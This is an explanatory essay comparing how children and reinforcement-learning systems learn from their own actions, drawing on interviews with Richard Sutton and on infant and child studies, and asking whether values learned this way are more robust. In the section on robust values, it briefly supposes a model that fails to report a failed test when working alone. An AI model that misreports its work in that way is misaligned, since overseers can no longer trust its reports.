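# Learning from one's own actions in children and in reinforcement learning, and what it implies for how robust values are

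## What does it mean to learn from one's own actions, and who says it matters?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Some of the people who built the field think young children learn in much the same way, by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model gets most of its knowledge by imitating text that people wrote. The comparison suggests that a child who found out for herself what happens when she takes other children's toys might hold on to the lesson better than one who only copied good manners from a sibling, and perhaps the same is true of machines. Developers use both kinds of training and have to decide how to mix them, so it would be useful to know whether values learned from one's own actions last better than values learned by imitation.

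Suppose a three-year-old girl grabs a truck from a friend, and the friend cries. Her brother watches from the sofa. Both now know roughly the same facts about grabbing trucks, but only the girl did the grabbing. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in a situation. A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to the possible responses to a prompt. The girl learns on-policy, from an action her own current policy produced, while her brother learns off-policy, from an action someone else's policy produced. If the girl watches a video of the scene when she is ten, she also learns off-policy, because a much earlier version of her policy produced the action.

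On-policy lessons matter partly because they always concern things the learner actually does, while the brother may be learning about a mistake he was never going to make.

### The two training objectives

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of mostly human text. Post-training is everything after that, and is meant to shape the model's behavior, including how it answers, what it refuses, and how it goes about a long task. Its two main tools are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL).

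Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. Write x for a prompt, d for the response that the developer supplies, and π(d | x) for the probability that the model currently gives to that response. SFT adjusts the model so as to increase

> log π(d | x), averaged over the pairs of x and d in the dataset.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so training pushes the model toward each token of d. Pretraining does the same with raw text. SFT is off-policy imitation when a person or another model wrote d.

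In RL the developer supplies no d. The model samples a response y from its own probabilities, and then something scores it, perhaps a program that checks the answer, perhaps a second model that predicts how people would rate it. The update increases

> A(x, y) · log π(y | x), averaged over responses y that the model itself samples.

A is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. A common way to calculate it is to subtract the whole group's average score from the score of y. Say the model tries a math problem four times and gets it right once, earning 1 for that attempt and 0 for each of the others. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero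 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The two objectives differ in where the response comes from (a dataset or the model) and in how much weight it gets (the same for every response, or more for the ones that went well). A model needs some signal about its own responses to learn from them. If every response it samples gets a weight of 1, the updates cancel out on average. This is because probabilities must add up to one, so pushing toward each response in proportion to how often it already occurs leaves the probabilities unchanged.

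### Whose action, and what kind of signal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton distinguishes two forms of that signal, evaluative and instructive feedback, in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. Evaluative feedback indicates how good an action was without showing what the learner should have done, while instructive feedback shows what to do. Either kind can concern the learner's own action or someone else's, which gives four cases.

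| | The signal is how it turned out | The signal is what to do |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own action | The girl grabs the truck and her friend cries. RL: a model writes a program and the tests pass or fail. | A toddler says "he goed home" and a parent answers "yes, he went home". On-policy distillation: a model writes a response and a teacher model corrects it token by token. |
| Someone else's action | The brother sees the grab and hears the crying. RL from records: a model learns from another system's attempts and their scores. | A boy copies the way his older sister asks for a turn. SFT: a model learns to reproduce responses that a person or another model wrote. |

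In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own response. At each token, a teacher model computes the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. So the student trains on its own responses, including its mistakes, but it learns to imitate the teacher.

You can't always tell from a method's name which case applies. A developer can let a model answer a set of questions, throw away the wrong answers and run SFT on the rest. Those responses are the model's own, and sorting the right answers from the wrong ones is the evaluation. RL can also be off-policy, and Sutton counts off-policy learning among its standard tools.

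The girl and her brother observe the same outcome and differ only in whose action it was. RL and ordinary SFT differ both in whose responses the model learns from and in the kind of signal. If an RL-trained model held its values better than an SFT-trained one, the cause might be the model's own actions, the evaluative signal, or both. A cleaner test would compare on-policy distillation with SFT on responses by the same teacher. Both use an imitation signal, but in on-policy distillation the model learns from its own responses. Comparing on-policy distillation with RL would instead test the effect of the signal, since the model learns from its own responses in both.

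A friend's crying acts as a low score for the girl only if she minds it, or minds the scolding that follows. In RL the developer writes the scoring rule, but a theory about learning from consequences doesn't by itself explain where a child gets hers.

### Sutton and Patel on children

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on RL, sees children as a clear example of learning from experience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children imitate at first and learn from experience later. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He said that in their first six months, babies wave their hands and move their eyes without being given examples of how to do so. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, he said, but it has no target for the movements that produce it. Sutton added that psychology recognizes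 no basic animal learning process called imitation, only processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control.

Sutton claimed that normal life never supplies data about which action to take. Patel offered school as a counterexample, since it looks much like training data. Sutton withdrew the "never", but he called formal schooling an exception and a poor basis for a theory. Patel then cited Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to processing the meat so that it poisons nobody. As Patel relays it, Henrich's view is that no individual could reason out all of these steps, so young hunters have to copy their elders and then make small adjustments. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but he considered it a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

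Much of this disagreement seems to be about what each of them wants to explain. Patel wants to know what got humans to the moon. Sutton wants to know what humans share with other animals, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel's question looks more relevant to values, because squirrels have no rules about sharing. Even if trial and error is the foundation of all animal learning, as Sutton believes, children could still learn their rules about sharing mostly from other people. Which of them is right about actual children is a question for developmental psychology.

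Sutton's denial is also narrower than it first sounds, because he rules out only a supplied target for the learner's own output. He told Patel that animals do learn from seeing one thing follow another, and that a learner builds its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward only a small (though crucial) part. On this view, the brother on the sofa can still learn a lot.

Sutton made the same argument more sharply in 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, he said that no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody gives it examples of how its muscles should twitch. A pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but no one tells her which muscle movements to make to pronounce "Paris". Javed, Sutton's former student, added that the same movements would produce a different sound in a different body. Sutton also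 called learning from others "extremely important", but he doesn't think it is literally supervised learning.

This is a good point about muscles but a much weaker one about conduct. It does mark a difference from language models, which output tokens, so a supplied response gives them a complete target. A boy who copies his sister's way of asking for a turn has to find his own mouth movements, but he still takes from her the choice to ask instead of grabbing, which is the part that matters for values.

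### The same idea applied to machines and adults

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that learning from one's own actions matters for machines. Silver, another former student of Sutton's, worked on the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The paper argues that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not better than people, and that useful human data is running out. Silver and Sutton therefore expect future agents to learn mostly from data they generate by interacting with an environment. Their example is AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proofs. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more.

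Silver and Sutton also distinguish two kinds of evaluative feedback. An expert who reads a cake recipe and calls it good is giving a "human prejudgement", while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a "grounded reward", which measures a consequence. RL from human ratings evaluates a model's own actions, but the rater may never learn what the model's advice led to. Similarly, a parent who disapproves of grabbing on principle is closer to giving a prejudgement, while the friend's tears are closer to a grounded reward because the grabbing caused them. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton concede that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

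The paper comes closest to the subject of values when it discusses how to steer such agents. It proposes a reward function that combines grounded signals, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a user who wants to get fitter, and that changes when the user reports being dissatisfied. The reward can therefore be corrected while the agent is still learning. The proposal does not address whether an agent would keep what it had learned once the reward changed.

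Jason Wei, who trains language models, applies the idea to adults. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, he advises people to be "on-policy", by which he means taking their own actions and learning from the rewards instead of copying other people's successes. He used to study how others had succeeded and try to do the same, but he came to think he could never surpass them that way because they relied on strengths he lacked. One of his own strengths was that he liked reading through large amounts of data, so he spent days reading a dataset and giving each annotator personal feedback, with good results.

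Wei still puts imitation first. School gets a person to the point of sometimes succeeding, as human examples do for a model. This is necessary because if every attempt fails, none has a positive advantage, so there is nothing to reinforce. Wei's advice to stop copying is entirely about outperforming the teacher, so it doesn't obviously apply to someone who wants to be as honest as the teacher.

After the interview, Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and RL are continuous and that each helps the other. He describes next-token prediction as RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and receives a reward according to how well it predicted the real one. If the model samples one token and scores 1 for matching the human text and 0 otherwise, the average RL update points in the same direction as the SFT update, toward the human token,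 but its size is multiplied by the probability the model already gave that token. If that probability was one in a thousand, the RL update is a thousand times smaller, because the model almost never samples the right token. So the two are continuous in Patel's sense, but their updates differ most in relative size when the model gave the human token a low probability, which is where it has the most to gain from being shown. Over a long response, they also differ because SFT makes each new prediction from the human's preceding words, while RL makes it from the model's own.

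Patel thinks that people do things analogous to both SFT and RL, but that no machine-learning method describes human learning exactly. He also points out that evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, while developers work in the reverse order, first producing an imitator and then applying RL to it.

By 2026 Sutton and Silver had each founded a company based on this argument. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that Sutton had launched Oak Lab with Javed to develop systems that learn from experience instead of large datasets. That July, Sutton told a conference in China that an agent should explore for itself like a baby while it is running, using only actions, observations and reward, according to Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that discovers all knowledge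 through its own experience, with no pretraining, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

Sutton's criticism of current language models has limits, though. He told Sequoia that prior knowledge and new learning should complement each other, and he complained mainly that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he criticizes models that don't evaluate their own output as they run, and he counts the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery.

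### The claim about values

None of the texts discussed here makes the whole argument that children and RL systems both learn from the consequences of their own behavior and that values learned this way are therefore more robust. Silver and Sutton make the claim about machines, but they are writing about capability. Sutton makes the claim about children in his interviews. Wei advises learning on-policy and extends that advice from models to people. Patel brought up values near the end of their interview, when he said that parents try to give their children robust values without planning their whole lives, and he thought that developers might take a similar attitude to AI. He didn't say that the values had to come from the child's own trial and error, and he used the word "teach" for how parents pass them on. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to agree on, and said that children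 will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

The last step, from learning by one's own actions to robust values, therefore needs separate support, and "robust values" needs a definition. A value here is a lasting disposition to favor some outcomes or conduct over others, which an observer infers from behavior across many situations. "Robust" refers to three separate properties.

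- Retention is whether the value survives later learning. The girl stops grabbing, then moves to a nursery where everyone grabs. A developer trains a model to be honest, then trains it further on writing sales copy.
- Transfer is whether the value carries over to unlike situations. The girl who no longer grabs trucks may or may not wait her turn on the slide, and a model that is honest in conversation may or may not report a failed test when it is working alone on a program.
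- Resistance is whether the value holds under pressure or manipulation, such as an older child's dare or a user who spends an hour arguing that this particular lie would be harmless.

A value can have one of these without the others. For example, a habit of never touching trucks could last for years without extending to anything else.

Sutton's views on retention and transfer support the thesis less than one might expect. When Patel asked whether RL had shown the kind of transfer that a general agent would need, Sutton answered that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but in his view nothing in it favors solutions that generalize well. RL on language models also uses gradient descent. On retention, he told Sequoia that the loss of old knowledge during new training is "totally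 curable". He proposes a better algorithm, with a separate learning rate for every weight, so that most weights barely change, and a steady supply of new random units in the network. His explanation doesn't depend on whether the new training data came from the learner's own actions.

Sutton comes closest to the thesis on resistance while discussing a different subject, digital minds that send out copies of themselves to learn things and then merge the results. He warned Patel that knowledge from outside could contain hidden goals that would change or even destroy the mind that took it in. In this case, the source of an agent's knowledge affects whether the agent keeps its own goals. But Sutton is worried about contamination, and an agent that learned everything first-hand would avoid that danger but could still have picked up bad or weak values by itself.

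## Do children learn by acting or by copying?

Sutton says that children learn by trying things and not by imitating, while Patel thinks they copy a great deal. Acting and observing usually happen together, so watching children at home won't show how much they learn from each. A baby who pushes a cup off her high chair practices the push, sees the cup fall and hears her father groan within a second or two. To find out what the pushing contributes, a researcher needs to compare her with a baby who sees and hears the same things without pushing anything.

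### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein made that comparison with kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). Their main group was eight pairs of kittens that had spent their first 8 to 12 weeks in the dark. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten was harnessed to one end of a beam and could walk around a post in the middle. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end, so it moved whenever the first kitten did. The two kittens saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

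Held and Hein then lowered each kitten toward a tabletop. A normal kitten stretches out its paws as the surface gets close. The walkers did this, but the riders did not. Held and Hein also tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. The walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders went either way. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders had caught up.

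The walker was learning on-policy, since its own policy produced everything it saw, while the rider was learning from the walker's actions. Neither kitten got a reward for walking well. If the result is sound, it is evidence that a learner's own actions matter, but it doesn't show whether evaluative feedback matters.

The rider may also have become bored and stopped looking at the stripes, in which case it differed from the walker in attention as well as in control. Richard Walk and colleagues tested this idea in the 1980s and reported that kittens could learn to judge depth without walking if they had something interesting to watch. So the carousel shows that walking was enough, but not that it was necessary. It is still the clearest illustration of the comparison, and machine-learning researchers have since built their own version.

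### What babies learn from their own movements

In the 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied one end of a ribbon to a baby's ankle and the other end to a mobile above the crib. When the baby kicked, the mobile moved, and harder kicks moved it more. Within minutes, babies of two or three months typically kick at least twice as often as before. This closely resembles reinforcement learning, because the mobile's movement rewards the baby's own action. Rovee-Collier and David Rovee reported the method in *Conjugate Reinforcement of Infant Exploratory Behavior* (1969). Babies in a control group, who saw an experimenter move the mobile, did not kick more.

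Learning to walk takes far more practice. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. At that rate, six hours would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. Nobody tells the infant which leg movements to make, so Sutton's description fits walking very well.

Falls fit the comparison with RL less well. If they worked like low scores in RL, they would make an infant less likely to repeat what she had just done. Danyang Han and Adolph (2021), in *The Impact of Errors in Infant Development*, examined 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls and went back to playing within seconds. They didn't then avoid walking, or the objects and steps involved in the fall. Han and Adolph suggest that infants benefit from not being deterred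 by their errors, because they keep practicing. Infants are clearly practicing through their own actions, but it's not certain that the punishment of falling teaches them much.

Acting may also help infants understand what other people are doing. Three-month-olds can't reliably pick things up, so Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", which let them lift toys by swatting at them. In *Action Experience Alters 3-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Others' Actions* (2005), the infants then watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. Infants who had already used the mittens looked longer when the person reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new place, as if the change of goal surprised them. Infants who watched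 the reaching before using the mittens showed no such difference.

That control group had no relevant experience, so the comparison can't show whether the other infants learned from acting or from seeing toys get picked up. A later experiment by Sarah Gerson and Woodward added infants who watched someone else use the mittens, and only the infants who had used the mittens themselves recognized the goal.

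Researchers have since questioned the sticky-mittens findings. Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan (2015) found that sticky mittens were no better than ordinary ones for learning to reach. In *Three-Month-Old Infants Attribute Goals to a Non-Human Agent* (2011), Yuyan Luo found that untrained three-month-olds could attribute a goal to a moving box. Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck reviewed the paradigm in 2021 and argued that its results are less consistent, and open to more explanations, than their fame suggests. Mittens may help infants understand why someone is reaching, but infants can evidently form some notion of a goal without them.

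In *Shifting goals*, Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015) gave eight-month-olds a harder task, pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach. Forty-eight infants had 13 attempts each, and an experimenter demonstrated the solution before some attempts. Another 24 infants only watched the experimenter pull the cloth, each for as long as a matched infant had spent on the task. All the infants then saw a woman repeatedly pull one of two cloths to get the toy on it, and then the toys switched places.

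Infants who had become good at pulling looked about 2.4 seconds longer when the woman reached for the same cloth with a new toy on it. They seemed to have understood that she wanted the old toy. Infants who were still clumsy looked about 2.7 seconds longer when she reached for the other cloth, as if they thought she had wanted the first cloth itself. The infants who had only watched showed no reliable preference, even though they saw an average of 24 competent pulls, while the active infants made only 6.4.

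This is limited evidence, because the active group as a whole, skilled and clumsy infants together, had no stronger preference for either event than the watchers did. The difference appears only after sorting the infants by how well they did, and success can't be randomly assigned. Gerson and colleagues did check that the two halves were similar in age, attention and initial skill, which makes it more likely that learning to pull mattered. But the active infants had also watched demonstrations, so the experiment compares acting plus watching with watching alone.

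In *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) ran a larger study, with 80 nine-month-olds. Half of the infants practiced hooking toys with a cane before a test of whether they understood what someone else was using it for, and half took the test first. In the test, an experimenter placed the cane around one of two toys, and the infant then chose a toy. Infants who practiced first chose the experimenter's toy 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. The reported effect size is d = 0.48, a difference of about half a standard deviation between the averages, but the printed averages and standard deviations imply a value closer to 0.65.

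This is a respectable effect for three and a half minutes of training, but it is hard to say what caused it. The experimenter helped infants to pull, demonstrated the action and praised them, and no group only watched. She also gave infants the toy after every attempt, including failed ones. Unlike in the cloth study, infants who used the cane more skillfully after training did not understand the experimenter's goal any better. Chung and colleagues suggest that getting the toy regardless may have taught even the clumsy infants what the cane was for. If so, taking part mattered more to their learning than seeing whether their own pull had worked.

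### Narrow lessons, and lessons without any action

What children learn from their own actions can be narrow. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), Adolph placed nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap with a toy on the far side. The infants had been sitting up for months but crawling for only a few weeks. When sitting, they judged well how far they could lean and refused to reach across gaps that were too wide. On their hands and knees, the same infants leaned out over gaps far too wide and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them.

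If the infants had learned that drops are dangerous, their posture shouldn't have mattered. Adolph concluded that they had instead learned to keep their balance while sitting, which involves different muscles and a different pivot from crawling. She had found the same thing on slopes. Infants learned over many weeks of crawling which slopes were too steep, but once they could walk, they went straight over the edge of the steep ones.

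The mobile task shows the same pattern. Three-month-olds remember it for about a week, but Rovee-Collier and her colleagues found that even after one day, infants no longer treated it as the same task if more than one of the mobile's five pieces had been swapped. These lessons have decent retention but poor transfer. Babies are an extreme case, and balance is an especially bodily skill, so a six-year-old's lesson about lying may not be as narrow. But learning something from one's own actions doesn't guarantee that it will carry over to new situations.

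Infants can also learn about actions that they have never performed. In *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants*, de Klerk, Southgate and Csibra (2016) showed videos of infants' legs stepping on a treadmill to 24 infants who couldn't yet walk. A gray panel hid the legs for 0.4 seconds, and then the stepping resumed at either the right point in the movement or the wrong one. The infants looked longer when it resumed at the wrong point, so they must have been tracking steps they could not take. They showed no such difference when the video was upside down, which suggests that they relied on having seen people walk. However, the sample was small, and the difference between the upright and upside-down results was not itself statistically significant.

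Monroy, Gerson and Hunnius (2017), in *Infants’ Motor Proficiency and Statistical Learning for Actions*, found that infants can learn action sequences by watching, and that their own motor skill helps them learn sooner. The researchers showed 48 infants aged 8 to 11 months a long series of actions on a toy, in which certain actions always followed certain others. One pair of actions used the whole hand and another used a pincer grip between thumb and forefinger, which some of the infants had not mastered. The infants learned to look ahead to the next action in both pairs, but they did so sooner for the grip they mostly used themselves.

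### The learning trap

Learning from one's own actions has another weakness. If a boy lends out a toy truck, gets it back broken and never lends anything again, he won't find out that most of his friends are careful. An agent that avoids an option gets no more feedback about it, so a mistaken belief that the option is bad can last forever. Psychologists call this a learning trap, and it affects any agent that learns only from its own actions. The standard remedy in RL is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that don't currently look best.

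In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) showed players 16 blocks, one at a time. Each block had spots or stripes, in black or white. Three of the four combinations were "zaffs", which earned a star or sticker when the player put them on a machine. The fourth, for example white stripes, lost the player two. Players could try each block or put it away. They learned nothing about a block they put away, so they could get trapped in a mistaken belief about which blocks to avoid.

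A player who loses two stars on a white striped block might reasonably guess that all white blocks are bad. She then puts away the white spotted ones, which would have earned her a star each, and so never discovers her mistake. Most of the 42 adults in the first study did something like this. Only 10% ended up with the correct rule, while 69% settled on a simpler rule about color or pattern alone.

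In the next study, 70% of children aged four to seven found the correct rule, but this figure is inflated because Liquin and Gopnik excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. They repeated the procedure without that exclusion in a third study of 64 children and 45 adults. The odds of finding the correct rule were still about ten times as high for four- and five-year-olds as for adults, and about three times as high for six- and seven-year-olds.

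Children and adults gave similar answers when asked to predict whether each of the first few blocks was a zaff, but children were more likely to try a block they expected to lose on. According to a statistical model of their choices, the youngest children did so about 76% of the time, the older children 28% and the adults 6%. Trying these blocks reduced the children's rewards. Four- and five-year-olds finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, against 11.16 stars for the adults, even though the children understood the blocks better. But they had trouble applying the rule to blocks of a new color.

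A final study helps separate a learner's own action from the information it produces. This time Liquin and Gopnik chose the blocks for the players. They gave some players all four kinds, as a typical child would have tried, and others only three, as a typical adult would have. Of those given all four kinds, 59% of young children and 43% of adults found the correct rule, compared with 16% of children and 6% of adults given three.

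So the adults could learn the rule from tests they would not have chosen themselves. People's choices mattered in this task because those choices determined what evidence they saw, and the evidence worked about as well when somebody else had selected it. Observation can therefore supply evidence that a learner's own choices would miss, an advantage that the thesis about learning from one's own actions tends to leave out. For example, the boy who no longer lends his trucks could escape the trap by watching what happens when his sister lends hers.

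Young children are not good at every kind of trial and error, either. In *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, Hill and colleagues had 385 people, from three-year-olds to adults, learn where to reach when the only feedback was whether a reach had earned a reward. The youngest did poorly when they could reach anywhere along a continuous target and the reward depended on chance. They did much better when the target had separate sections or when a correct reach always earned a reward. In this task, exploration increased with age, the opposite of the pattern with the blocks. Hill and colleagues attribute this partly to young children's unsteady hands, because deliberately varying a movement is less useful when it already varies by accident. Their results fit the idea that young children can learn from reward alone if the problem is simple enough.

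### Learning an act by watching it

The best-known evidence that children copy comes from Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross, in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (1961). They studied 72 nursery-school children with an average age of a little over four. A third of the children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll in unusual ways, such as sitting on it, punching its nose and hitting it on the head with a mallet, while saying things like "Pow". Another third watched an adult play quietly, and the rest saw no adult model. Later, in another room with a doll and other toys, many of the children who had seen the attack repeated the same acts and phrases. Children in the other groups hardly ever did.

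The experiments with the inflatable doll are good evidence that children can learn a specific new act by watching. The children already knew how to swing an arm, but they copied the adult's use of the mallet, choice of target and words, and nobody had rewarded them for any of it. The doll springs back up when hit, which tends to encourage hitting, and critics have reasonably doubted how much these experiments reveal about real violence.

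Bandura's 1965 follow-up separated learning an act from choosing to perform it. Sixty-six children watched a film of a man attacking the doll. In one version another adult praised him and gave him treats, in another the adult scolded and spanked him, and in a third nothing happened to him. Left alone with the doll, children who had seen him punished copied him the least. Bandura then offered all the children juice and stickers for showing what the man had done, and the differences between the groups disappeared, so the children who had seen the punishment had learned the acts just as well as the others.

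Sutton could accept part of this, since he agrees that animals learn by seeing one event follow another. A child who sees an attack lead to a scolding has learned a prediction, which she can then use to decide what to do, as in any other trial-and-error problem. But the prediction doesn't explain where she got the mallet routine. She had never tried it, so a reward had nothing to strengthen until she copied it.

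The experiment is also a reason to be careful about inferring values from behavior. The children who left the doll alone looked gentler than the rest, but offering them juice and stickers was enough to get them to reproduce the attack.

Children even copy acts that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it in an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When the box was transparent and they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children mostly still copied it.

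In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first praised children aged three to five for pointing out which actions were unnecessary. Then they showed the children new puzzle boxes and, in one experiment, told them not to do anything silly or extra. The children still copied unnecessary steps. Lyons and colleagues think that children automatically take an adult's deliberate action to be part of how the object works. Other psychologists think the children are learning how people are supposed to do the task, or are trying to get along with the adult.

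On any of these explanations, the child doesn't learn the useless step from the box itself. The step takes effort and never gets her the prize any faster, so a learner who cared only about the prize would have no reason to keep it. Approval from adults might be what rewards the step. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, says researchers don't yet know whether children inherit a drive to copy or acquire one because people have approved of their copying before. If they acquire it, trial and error would have produced a habit of imitating.

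Children's own experience affects when they copy others. In an experiment by Rebecca Williamson, Andrew Meltzoff and Ellen Markman, three-year-olds tried to open a drawer that either slid easily or stuck. They then saw an adult press a button before opening a similar drawer. Children whose own drawer had stuck were more likely to press the button when their turn came, even though all of them now had a drawer that slid easily. Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, points out that this needn't involve a rule such as "copy others when you fail". A stuck drawer is surprising, and animals of many species pay more attention after a surprise. She notes that even pigeons are more likely to copy actions that led to a food they currently want.

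### Where the ability to copy comes from

For several decades many psychologists would have rejected Sutton's claim that imitation isn't a basic process, because Meltzoff had reported that newborns less than an hour old stuck out their tongues when an adult did. If that finding was right, babies would be able to imitate before they had learned anything by acting.

That evidence now looks weak. Heyes describes a study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) that tested about 100 newborns at four ages on a range of gestures. It checked, for example, whether babies stuck out their tongues more often after seeing someone else do it than after seeing a different gesture, because an excited baby might stick out her tongue at anything. It found no imitation. Meltzoff and others objected to the methods, but a later meta-analysis of 336 effect sizes found that differences in method couldn't explain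 why results varied. Results did depend on which laboratory did the work, and positive results were more likely to be published. There is now little reason to assume that newborns can imitate, though it is hard to prove that they can't.

Imitation then needs some other explanation, and finding one is harder than it looks. A baby can see her mother's raised eyebrows but can only feel her own, so how does she know which muscles would make her face look like that? Psychologists call this the correspondence problem, and it is very close to Sutton's argument about muscles.

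Heyes argues that babies learn the correspondence by seeing and doing the same thing at about the same time. When a baby smiles and her father smiles back, the feeling of smiling becomes linked to the sight of a smile. After enough repetition, the sight alone can set off the movement. She can then copy a new sequence of movements by combining links she already has. Adults provide much of this experience because they constantly copy babies.

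If this is right, experimenters should be able to teach people the wrong links, and they have. When an adult sees someone's index finger move, the muscles of her own index finger normally become slightly active. But after she practices moving her little finger whenever she sees an index finger move, she shows more activity in the little finger instead. Heyes also notes that robots have learned to imitate by forming associations of this kind. These findings don't rule out some inborn help, but they show that ordinary learning can produce imitation and change it.

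On Heyes's account, the ability to imitate depends on one's own actions, since a baby who never moved couldn't link seeing an action with doing it. That supports Sutton's claim that imitation isn't basic. But Heyes's mechanism is closer to Pavlovian conditioning than to RL, because the baby only needs to experience the two together. Like the kitten, it learns from its own actions without needing a reward or other evaluative feedback.

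Heyes does give trial and error a role when a learner can compare her own attempt with what she is copying. Someone learning the OK sign can look at her own fingers, and someone learning a word can listen to herself. She tries variations and keeps the ones that come closest. The babbling baby in Sutton's example could learn this way, because her mother gives her a sound to aim for, even though she has no example of how to move her tongue.

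### Other people's choices as a kind of reward

Once people can copy, they have to combine what others do with what they have found out for themselves. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, studied how adults do it. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, one of which was more likely to win a point. On some trials they saw which symbol another player had chosen but not whether it had won. (The other player was really a computer.)

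Write Q for how good the learner currently thinks a symbol is. When she chooses it herself and receives a reward r, a standard RL model updates her estimate as follows:

> Q ← Q + α_own · (r − Q)

The learning rate α_own determines how far a single result moves the estimate. The model that best explained how people responded to a competent player used nearly the same formula when they saw that player choose the symbol:

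> Q ← Q + α_other · (1 − Q)

Here 1 replaces the reward r, so the learner treats the other player's choice as if she had tried the symbol herself and won. If she rates a symbol at 0.5, and α_own is 0.3 and α_other is 0.1, winning with it herself would raise the rating to 0.65, and seeing someone else choose it would raise it to 0.55. These numbers are illustrative, but the learning rate was higher for people's own results than for other players' choices in all three experiments, which had 24, 44 and 302 participants.

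Najar and colleagues compared this with a model in which seeing a choice only biases the learner's next decision. That model predicts that the influence should fade quickly, but in the data it lasted over several choices. Copying had changed what people preferred, at least for symbols on a screen. However, participants had to select the other player's symbol themselves before they could continue, so they were performing the act as well as watching it, which may have made the effect last.

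People also stopped copying a player who usually chose the worse symbol, even though they never saw that player's results. The proposed explanation is that they came to trust a player who often agreed with what they already believed. This works if the learner's own experience has taught her roughly which choices are better. By the same rule, a learner with mistaken preferences would come to trust people who share her mistakes.

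### How much of Sutton's denial survives

Sutton is mostly right about the first months of life. We lack good evidence that newborns imitate, and by two or three months babies learn readily from the effects of their own kicks. He is probably also right that children build imitation from simpler kinds of learning. But imitation can still be a major part of how an older child learns, just as reading is a major part of school even though nobody is born able to read. By age three or four, children pick up entire routines from a single adult, and they copy even when copying gets them nothing from the object in front of them.

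The type of skill matters as much as age. Nobody can learn to balance by watching, so Sutton is almost entirely right about walking. Learning to make tools involves both acting and copying. Heyes notes that learning to make a stone hand axe takes hundreds of hours of practice, and that copying someone's exact hand movements is of limited use because every stone is different. In one experiment, groups of people built towers out of dry spaghetti, and later groups improved just as much when they saw only the finished towers as when they watched the builders at work. Such learners still get a goal or a result from others, but they have to work out the movements themselves.

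Patel's example of seal hunters and Sutton's example of babies are therefore compatible. A young hunter may need thousands of his own throws to use a harpoon well and still have to learn the order of the steps in a hunt from his elders. Heyes gives the similar example of cassava, a root that contains cyanide. People in many cultures make it safe by cutting, soaking and drying it in a fixed sequence, with little idea of why this works. Someone who tried to learn the sequence by trial and error might be poisoned before she found it.

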